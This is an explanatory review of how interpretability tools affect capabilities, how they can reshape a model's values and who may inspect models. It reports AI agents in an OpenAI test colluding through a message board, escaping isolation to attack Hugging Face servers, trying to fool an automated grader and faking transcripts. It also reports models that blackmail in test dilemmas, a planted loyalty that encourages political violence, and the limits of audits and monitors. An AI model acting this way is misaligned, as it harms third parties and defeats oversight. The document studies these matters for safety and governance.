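The experiment does not show that this is faster or cheaper than training. Astra's successful attempt took 20.3 hours and up to 50 batches of test runs. With a limit of 25 batches, the score reached only 14.1%, though Maier points out that Astra made only one attempt at each limit, so luck may explain part of the difference. Goedecke expects ordinary training to remain the best way to improve models.

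### Autoencoders for choosing where to edit

Interpretability can also guide ordinary training. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 3,865 number theory problems and recorded how much each weight changed. They then used sparse autoencoders to decide where to apply those changes to the original model.

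For every feature in a layer, they divided its average activation on number theory by its average on other branches of mathematics. A feature that averaged 0.8 on number theory and 0.1 elsewhere would score 8. A layer's score was that of its highest-scoring feature, and 14 of the 34 layers scored at least 4. The researchers also tried projecting the weight changes onto the relevant autoencoder features, so that only the part matching those features remained. The results were:

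| Where the researchers applied the changes | Number theory score | Subjects with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 29.6% | – |
| All 34 layers | 30.0% | 0 of 7 |
| The 14 chosen layers, after projection | 33.9% | 0 of 7 |
| A hand-picked block of middle layers | About 37% | 3 of 7 |
| The 14 chosen layers, without projection | 39.4% | 5 of 7 |

Projection failed because it kept at most 3.5% of the size of the changes. Lei and colleagues think this is because autoencoder features describe what activations represent, while training changes how the weights compute. Larger autoencoders did not solve the problem.

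Choosing layers with the autoencoders worked better, but the new skill came from ordinary training. The 37% for the hand-picked layers is calculated from the reported test statistic. It is only about 2.4 percentage points below the best result, a difference that could easily be chance on 540 problems. When the researchers raised the cutoff from 4 to 4.5, which left 11 layers, every significant gain disappeared. They tested one model and mainly one branch of mathematics, so the study is modest evidence that interpretability can make training more effective.

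### The dispute over the track record

In online debates, one defender of transparency research (largely the same work as interpretability) argued that it has helped safety with almost no effect on capabilities, and challenged critics to name one major advance it had decisively influenced. Critics cited the Hyena architecture. They also argued that interpretability is meant to help people build reliable systems, and that any debugging tool good enough for this will also help them build more capable ones.

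Both sides are partly right, in part because they use different standards. Research on induction heads influenced H3 and Hyena but was probably not decisive. The critics' argument about debugging explains why useful tools should have some effect on capability, but it doesn't show how large that effect is compared with the benefit to safety.

A stronger version of the criticism holds that making models more capable is easier than aligning them and that many more people work on it, so any general insight will probably produce capability gains first. One critic thought that papers using interpretability for capability already outnumbered those using it for alignment. But if developers have many easy ways to improve a model, one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be extremely valuable because researchers have so few. This reply holds only if interpretability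 provides such an approach, and its tools for detecting deception are still unreliable.

The critics therefore prefer narrow research on what models value to general research on how networks work. They expect general research to produce many insights, most of them easier to apply to capabilities than to safety. Defenders reply that exploratory work can reveal dangers nobody knew to look for. Some also think it helps that interpretability attracts people who would otherwise work directly on making models more capable.

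### Whether commercial value helps safety

Some people think it would be good for interpretability to increase capability a little. Companies choose designs that perform well and sell, so if a readable model has no commercial advantage, they may give up readability for a small gain in performance. For instance, they might build a model that reasons entirely in its activations instead of writing its reasoning in English. If customers pay more for systems whose decisions they can inspect, companies have a reason to keep their models readable. An early commercial advantage could also matter for a long time, because later models tend to build on earlier designs.

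This concern is realistic because recent Claude and GPT models already reveal less in their written reasoning. But the argument applies only to gains that depend on a model staying readable. Once an engineer has used interpretability to find a better architecture, competitors can copy it without examining any model's internals. A company may also spend money on tools that find costly bugs and neglect tools that detect deception, which customers rarely notice.

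### What a fair measure would compare

A fair measure of how much interpretability speeds up AI capabilities would compare the pace of progress with the pace if the same people and computing power had gone to their next-best use. Suppose a company would need 24 months to build a more capable system, and ten interpretability researchers shorten this to 23. If they would otherwise have worked on safety tests that had no effect on the schedule, their research has sped up capabilities by a month. But if they would otherwise have worked on training methods that shortened the schedule to 22 months, choosing interpretability has slowed capabilities by a month.

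For a single technique, researchers can compare the result with that of the best simple alternative that uses the same amount of computing power. In the most successful versions of H3, the Qwen edit and the Gemma edit, an alternative that did not need the new technique achieved at least three-quarters of the main reported gain. The comparison should also count the computing power used to build the tools. Lei and colleagues note that training one public set of autoencoders took about 15% as much computing power as training the Gemma 2 model it was partly built for. Researchers could also measure general ability and safety before and after each change, though these scores would not reflect ideas that other people develop later.

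Published cases can exaggerate how much interpretability speeds up capabilities. Researchers are more likely to announce successes than failures, and a weak baseline makes a success look larger. A paper may also credit interpretability with inspiring a method that its designers would have thought of anyway.

Published cases may also leave out much of the spillover. Companies have little reason to reveal a method that gives them an advantage, and engineers who use a probe to fix a training run may never write a paper about it. These small savings could add up across thousands of experiments. A company could measure them by giving interpretability tools to only some of its engineering teams and comparing how quickly the two groups fix the same faults.

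## How precisely the tools can change a model's values

The methods that engineers use to repair a model can also change what it favours or refuses. Engineers can steer the model temporarily while it runs, make lasting edits to its weights, or control what it learns from each training example, which can prevent an unwanted trait from forming. Researchers have used each method to strengthen or weaken simple traits such as cheerfulness or flattery, but the changes often affect other behaviour too, and a prompt or ordinary training can often have the same effect.

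### Steering while the model runs

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, towards 50 different behaviours. For each one they wrote five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that did not, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a steering direction. They compared steering with simply telling the model what to be, as in "You are a pirate". Another AI model scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

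| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception or flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering seems to work best on dispositions the model already has. It cannot easily supply the facts and vocabulary needed to imitate Marie Curie. Unfortunately, many dangerous tendencies are dispositions. Power-seeking, flattery and hallucination were among the behaviours that steering increased most compared with prompting, by over 60 points for hallucination.

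As a side effect, steered answers were much less relevant to the question than prompted ones (44.0 against about 80) and much less coherent (49.3 against about 88). These average scores cover all trials, so they may include steering stronger than anyone would choose in practice. As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, the trait became more pronounced up to a point and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. They also found no useful way to predict from the activations which behaviours would be easy to steer.

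*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how far four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could be pushed before they got worse at other things. Raj steered seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal, acceptance of correction and a wish to survive. For each one, Raj chose the steering strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on three general tests by more than a set limit, then tried that setting on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with a limit of five.

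The one-point test is strict because a setting passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval stayed within the limit, so a harmless setting could fail by chance. The changes in behaviour carried over very well to new questions. But some settings that passed still damaged abilities Raj had not tried to protect, and changes in multiple-choice answers carried over unevenly to free writing. Steering one behaviour could also shift another, and the similarity between their steering directions only modestly predicted the size of the shift. A company that steered its model to flatter people less might therefore also change how readily the model accepts correction, and would have to test for this separately.

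Choosing which feature to steer is also difficult, because two features can look the same but do different things. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results, describes two features that both activate on the word "green". When researchers suppressed one of them and asked a model the colour of grass, the model answered "red". Suppressing the other didn't change that answer, but it did change the model's answer when they asked for green's numerical colour code.

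The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the feature that mattered from each of ten groups of three to five lookalikes. They scored its rankings from 0 for perfect to 1 for worst, so random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.446 when it saw the usual descriptions of each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each one influenced. Even with the extra information, Claude was much closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking.

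The same difficulty arose with a feature much closer to a model's values. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers amplified several features related to desperation, one at a time. One made the model blackmail the executive, and the others had no effect. That feature was connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features about discussing it. An engineer who relied on the labels could easily have chosen one of the others and concluded that the model was hard to corrupt.

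### Edits to the weights

Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations at every token, even though only a few of the model's components may be responsible for a behaviour. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a steering direction to find those components and then changes their weights, without further training.

For each component, they measure how closely its average output matches the steering direction. The result, *g*, runs from −1 for a component that opposes the behaviour to 1 for one that promotes it. The strength of the edit, λ, is:

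λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / s

Here *t* is a threshold below which the method leaves a component unchanged, and *s* controls the overall size of the edits. If *t* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.3, a component with a *g* of 0.5 gets an edit of strength 1, one with a *g* of −0.35 gets an edit of −0.5, and one with a *g* of 0.1 is unchanged. Each edit acts most strongly on inputs for which the component was already contributing to the behaviour.

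Sun and colleagues compared their edits with the best steering method at settings that did equally little harm to the model's other abilities. The edits did 17.2% better on safety and 9.8% better on truthfulness. This suggests that much of the damage from steering comes from changing parts of the model that have little to do with the target behaviour.

An edited model also runs on ordinary software at normal speed, so a company could distribute it like any other model. Recipients would have no steering program to notice or switch off. Someone with the original weights could see which ones had changed, but not necessarily what the changes were for.

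### Choosing what a model learns from an example

A single training example can teach a model several things. In February 2026, Goodfire published a plan, which it calls intentional design, to let developers choose which of these a model learns. In its example, a model that trains on many texts in which a model solves simple maths problems while talking like a pirate gets better at maths, but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time.

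During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small changes that would make the model more likely to write that text. Goodfire compares the gradient with the model's autoencoder features to see which concepts the example would strengthen. For one example, these include mathematics and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So". A developer could then write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and software would find the features with matching labels and remove their part of the gradient.

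Deleting the pirate direction from every gradient, the obvious method, eventually fails because the training data still rewards pirate speech and the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that remove the reward for learning the trait, so that training doesn't push the model to work around them.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain the idea mathematically. They study preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. In theory, the best result of such training is:

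new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

The reward adds up everything the data favours, including things nobody meant to favour, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose 1% of a model's correct answers are in pirate speech, the data accidentally gives pirate speech a reward of 2, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of a pirate answer by e^(2/0.5) = e^4, or about 55, which raises the share of pirate answers to about 36%. If the developer measures the pirate speech in each answer and subtracts its full reward, the share stays at 1%. If the measurement captures only half the reward, the share still rises to about 7%.

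Subtracting from the reward is one of four methods that Bhalla and colleagues tested. Developers can also remove the examples or words that teach the trait. They can tell the model to talk like a pirate during training, so that it learns to associate the style with the instruction and drops it when the instruction is gone. Or they can steer the model towards pirate speech during training, which also leaves it less to learn. The last two methods seem backwards because they encourage pirate speech, but the instruction or steering then accounts for the pirate speech in the preferred answers.

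To test the methods, the researchers planted five traits in Llama 3.1 8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of mentioning goblins. They did this by rewriting or replacing the replies to 5% of the prompts in its training data. Goblins then appeared in about half of the model's answers to a set of standard test questions. All four methods could substantially reduce the planted traits, but removing individual words worked less well for traits like overconfidence that are spread through a whole answer. Developers can also reverse the methods to strengthen a trait. Bhalla and colleagues did this to make a model more playful, for example, and to strengthen its safeguards.

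Goodfire's long-term plan is for a language model to use a written constitution to check what another model would learn from each training example and choose which lessons to keep. Whoever wrote the constitution would then have very fine control over the second model's values. For now, Goodfire says its techniques can shape "relatively simple behaviors". It also acknowledges that developers could fix the pirate problem in other ways, such as generating maths solutions without any pirate speech.

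### Tracing Olmo's unwanted behaviour to its training data

Developers can use the same tools to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before they train on it. Goodfire tested this on Dolci, the preference data used to train the Olmo models. The research institute Ai2 publishes these models with their training data and intermediate versions. Dolci contains about 260,000 pairs of replies, too many for anyone to read.

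Before training a model on the pairs, Bhalla and colleagues ran the replies through it and recorded which autoencoder features were more active in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones. They predicted that training would strengthen those features. After training, their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed (an R² of 0.9). The figure was 58% for behaviour that appears only in response to particular kinds of prompt. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

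The results are impressive, but the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself. The predictions might be less accurate for prompts unlike any in the training data. Most of the tests also used Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Olmo's data, rather than Olmo itself.

The most important finding was that preference training had weakened the model's safeguards. In some training pairs, the user presented a harmful request as part of a story, and the preferred reply complied while the rejected one refused. Ai2 reports that preference training made Olmo itself generally more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. *where do llm values come from*, a post on LessWrong, found a similar pattern in Olmo 3 7B, which became safer during the earlier stages of post-training and less safe during preference training.

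Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes what happened when the company tried to correct this and other problems:

| Unwanted behaviour | Result of the correction |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests presented as fiction | Refusals returned, and the model kept a similar gain in general ability |
| Inventing web links on sensitive subjects | Partly reduced |
| Flattering users who asked nonsensical physics questions | Not fully removed |
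| Mentioning goblins, a habit the researchers had planted | Greatly reduced |

Goodfire also found a cluster of examples that taught the model to write enthusiastic stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Nobody would have thought to test for this. An ordinary evaluation would probably have missed the physics flattery as well, because the model did not become more flattering overall.

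The method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* showed that users of a popular site for comparing chatbots often voted against refusals and for toxic answers. Reversing the labels on the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance.

But refusal may be an unusually easy case. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports attempts to remove behaviours from Olmo 3 7B by filtering an earlier stage of its training data. Many of the behaviours came back even when the researchers trained the model only on coding examples or only on reasoning examples. The researchers suspect that almost any such training shifts the model into acting like an assistant, and that the behaviours come with that role rather than from a small set of examples. Refusal was the main exception. If this is right, developers can trace some of a model's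 values to particular examples, but others have no single source to remove.

### The internal signal for political censorship

Cyberey and Evans looked for the source of existing censorship in three small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but they skipped it 60 to 75% of the time when asked about subjects likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party. On other prompts, including requests for help with crimes, they skipped it about 5% of the time or less.

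Most of this censorship would be hard to spot by looking only for refusals. Depending on the model, 33% to 44% of answers to the sensitive prompts skipped the reasoning but contained no standard refusal phrase. Many of these answers followed the Chinese government's position.

Cyberey and Evans found a direction in the activations of one of the models that closely tracked whether the model would skip its reasoning. Strengthening this direction suppressed the reasoning. Weakening it made the model reason normally and reveal information that training had led it to withhold but had not erased, such as why the Tiananmen Square crackdown is a taboo subject in China.

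This kind of control is currently rather blunt for a censor's purposes. In eight other open models, Cyberey and Evans strengthened a similar signal for refusal in general, and the average chance of refusing a harmless, everyday instruction rose from 1–3% to 47–100%. That would ruin a commercial chatbot, whose owner would want it to avoid a few subjects and answer everything else. The political censorship was also already in the models, so the study shows that someone can turn existing censorship up or down, which is easier than teaching a model a new list of forbidden subjects.

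### What interpretability adds to prompting and training

A company that wants to change its model's behaviour will usually try a prompt first. For personality traits, Bas and Novak found that steering had only a three-point advantage over prompting and made responses much less relevant and coherent. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, a prompt also restored far more of a model's hidden knowledge than steering did. But an operator can set the strength of steering with a number, and users cannot read steering or argue with it as they sometimes can with a system prompt.

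Ordinary training is a stronger competitor, because it makes lasting changes and developers already know how to do it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic used it to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas like the blackmail test. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it then resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

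| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice to users worked as well as 28 times as much data that resembled the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit Anthropic's constitution, and when the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

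Training on dilemmas similar to the test improved the model's test scores but not its behaviour in separate, broader audits, while training on advice improved both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike those dilemmas.

Training on documents can also change a model's values. Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, and the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of values, then gave both identical training in how to behave. The two models came to hold different values. This is close to what a controller would want, and it requires only documents, which a language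 model can write.

Good training methods are also becoming easier to find. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents could test each idea in about half an hour on a single processor. Their best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on tests the agents had not seen. Such agents could presumably train a model to flatter more if someone gave them that goal.

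Training still has a serious weakness. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of their methods worked much better than others.

Interpretability could help a controller most in predicting the effects of training. Lindsey's team wants to use it to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Developers could already use Goodfire's method to learn that a dataset would weaken a model's refusals, then fix the data before training. A controller with other aims could use the same forecast to check that a new bias would spread as intended, or to find and remove side effects that might reveal the bias, such as the antisemitic replies that followed the changes to Grok's prompt.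 None of the studies compares how training changes a model's deeper values with and without such forecasts, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

### Traits and lasting loyalties

Every change described so far concerns a trait, a tendency that testers can observe in ordinary conversation. Traits are fairly easy to install, even without interpretability. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes small models built to have odd habits. The researchers modified about 1.2% of one model's preference data to make it bring up Italian food, and about 1.8% of another's to make it mention submarines.

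A lasting loyalty would require much more. The model would have to recognize whose interests it served and put them first in situations its training never covered, even when other people told it not to. It would have to stay loyal through later training. A secret loyalty would also have to escape detection by auditors.

Some of these properties have appeared separately. The model in Anthropic's auditing game concealed a hidden objective, but that objective did not serve any particular person. The effects of Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through later training, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction. A loyalty to one person would have to survive training that pushed against it, for example if an army retrained the model to obey the law.

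None of these studies tried to install a lasting loyalty. They leave open whether anyone can do it with current methods, or already has.

Poor generalization would be a problem for a would-be dictator as well as for Anthropic. Suppose a ruler trains a model on thousands of staged orders to arrest journalists until it obeys nearly all of them. The model may have learned to serve the ruler, or only to obey orders that look like the staged ones. In the second case, it could still refuse a real order to arrest the legislature. Interpretability might help the ruler tell the difference, but Bhalla and colleagues' predictions were weakest for behaviour that depends on a particular kind of prompt. An order to arrest the legislature would be rare and specific, so the model's response to it may be hard to predict.

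## Who gets to inspect and edit the models

A ruler could inspect an AI army's model to check whether the army will obey, and a parliament could use much the same kind of inspection to check whether the army secretly serves the ruler. The inspection benefits whoever is allowed to examine the model. A hidden loyalty is hard to find without access to the model's weights or training data, and hard to install without the ability to change them.

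| Arrangement | Who can detect a hidden loyalty | Who can install one |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owner has access | The owner's staff, if managers let them look | The owner, or an employee or intruder who can alter the data or weights |
| The owner also admits chosen outsiders | Staff and the outsiders, within limits the owner sets | The owner, employees and intruders, and the outsiders if they may change the model |
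| A regulator has a legal right of access | Staff and the regulator, even if the owner objects | The owner, employees and intruders, and the government if it can order changes |
| Anyone can download the weights | Anyone with enough skill and computing power, though often without the training data | The original developer, and anyone who modifies a copy and passes it on |

Under any of these arrangements, an outsider could also try to plant a loyalty in a model by publishing text that a developer later collects as training data.

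If only the owner can inspect and edit a model, fewer people can misuse it, and an honest owner can still search for a loyalty planted by an employee or a foreign spy. But an owner who planted the loyalty has no reason to look for it or to let anyone else look. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

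### Searching for a secret loyalty

Ordinary training is enough to give a model a narrow loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and proposed an act such as sabotage or political violence that would help this politician, the models encouraged it. The 60,237 invented training conversations also included cases where the model had to refuse because the user did not hold such views or the act would help someone else.

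The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked the extreme views, and at most 1% where a different politician would benefit. The refusals in the training data made the loyalty this precise. A model trained without them also encouraged acts that helped other politicians 19% of the time.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by questioning them and by writing the beginnings of answers for them to continue, without looking at their internals. Success depended on what the auditor already knew:

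| What the auditor knew | Share of answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that trigger this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 0% to 17%, depending on the method and model |

An AI agent that ran whole conversations with the models did no better when it wasn't told the politician's name. When the agent knew both the name and the trigger, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits even before the researchers trained it to be loyal, so such answers are weak evidence of a planted loyalty.

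These results are less discouraging when there are only a few likely beneficiaries, such as a head of state or the developer's chief executive, because an auditor could test each name in turn. If 10% of answers revealed the loyalty once the auditor had the right name, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one of 30 independent answers revealed it. The auditor would still have to recognize that answer, which was easier for researchers who had planted the loyalty themselves.

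Searching the training data worked much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated random samples of 100 conversations by how concerning they were. It picked out the planted ones even when they made up only 3.125% of the data, or about three per sample, though less precisely than when they were more common. The diluted data still produced a loyalty that appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the intended conversations, but the researchers had kept the number of planted conversations at roughly 48,000. Lamerton and Roger also cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to install a simpler backdoor, a fixed phrase that triggers a fixed behaviour. A sample of 100 from millions of documents would almost certainly miss all 250, so an auditor would have to screen the whole collection.

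The study gives a strong reason to let auditors see training data, but only an indirect reason to let them see a model's internals, because Lamerton and Roger did not test any interpretability tools. They note that simple probes have detected backdoors in other models, but nobody knows whether probes would work on a model trained to evade them.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how much investigators depend on what an owner gives them. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, using agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents left each other messages in a service that supplied them with software, then exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server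 processes and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's security staff had linked an alert on June 27 to agents using the service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. The company noticed further suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed the breach on July 21.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they hoped to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. The investigators relied on:

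- a copy of the main message board
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, including their raw written reasoning
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers

They could not question the main model, an internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched both reports and found no mention of activations or interpretability. OpenAI may have examined the model's internals without reporting it, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

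Locking away a model that had just attacked another company was a sensible precaution, but it also removed a source of evidence that the agents would have found harder to manipulate than their transcripts. They had researched ways to falsify those transcripts, and at least 96 of them contained commands or results that an agent had faked. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out better-hidden ones. With access to the model, researchers could have rerun the transcripts through it and read its activations. They might not have learned much, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team has said that most existing methods struggle with large models doing long tasks, as Henry acknowledges.

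Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. This model had itself taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied about its findings but was not confident of being able to detect such lies.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, and the agreed questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. At first it supplied only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment, and reported no undisclosed redactions that mattered to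 its conclusions. It acknowledged making some decisions about the text knowing that companies might stop inviting investigators.

Better access to the models' internals was probably not necessary to prevent the breach. OpenAI was not running its current system for monitoring written reasoning at the time, but it says, in a passage Henry quotes, that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

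### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The breach led to demands for outsiders inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught an incident that began much earlier in development. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", following a similar pledge by Anthropic. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations:

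| Assessor | Subject of the assessment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, to find and repair faults |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

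Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's evaluators whose announced assessment centres on interpretability. The assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms of access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read raw reasoning, many past transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for anything more, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

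To limit conflicts of interest, Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for conflicts of their own. Its rules for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

The publication terms are more restrictive. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so such terms would have barred Transluce from publishing findings about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

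Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

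Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

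Even a thorough version of these assessments could miss a model's loyalty to someone at the top of the company. Apollo is investigating whether models work against their developer, but a model that secretly serves the developer's chief executive might never work against the developer. To find such a loyalty, assessors would need permission to check whether the model favours the people who invited them.

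### The talks to buy Goodfire

A model's owner can also gain control over inspection by buying the company that does it. While OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined to be bought because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. It became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors instead.

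If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Goodfire's researchers would probably have had better access to OpenAI's models and found faults sooner, but they could no longer have served as outside assessors of OpenAI. OpenAI would also have decided which of their tools and findings to publish, and whether they could keep examining rivals' models, as they did when they built probes for reward hacking in three open models. Other developers might have hesitated to give an OpenAI subsidiary access to their weights.

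Goodfire already has conflicts of interest as an inspector. It sells interpretability products, and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has invested in it. It therefore has reasons both to find problems at OpenAI and to keep OpenAI as a client. If OpenAI had bought it, Goodfire would have had mainly reasons to protect OpenAI's reputation. Few organizations can examine the internals of a leading model, so losing one would matter more than in an industry with many auditors.

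### Regulators and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A regulator with a legal right of access could examine a company's models without being invited, including models the company never releases. It could also demand the training data, where Lamerton and Roger found it easiest to detect a loyalty. A company that refused access would be breaking the law, but it could still hide things from the regulator, which would also need skilled staff.

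The danger is that the regulator may serve a government with its own plans for the model. Checking that a model will obey is the step in the lock-in argument that most needs interpretability, so a ruler who controlled the regulator would gain the ability that a cautious dictator lacks. Licensing has concentrated power over information before. *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* (Peter, 2025) notes that England's licensing of printing presses gave a London guild a near-monopoly that lasted almost two centuries. A law could reduce this danger by giving inspectors no power to change a model and by making them answer to courts or the legislature as well as the executive.

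Governments may also want access because they distrust the developer. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

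According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The Pentagon's concern resembles the fear of secret loyalties. An army that relies on a model has good reason to check whether the model would follow its developer's wishes in a crisis. Interpretability could help answer this, and an army that trusted the answer might not need to exclude the developer. But the developer's influence also supported the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the army could edit the model on its own, it could remove both a hidden loyalty to the company and the model's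 refusal to spy on citizens.

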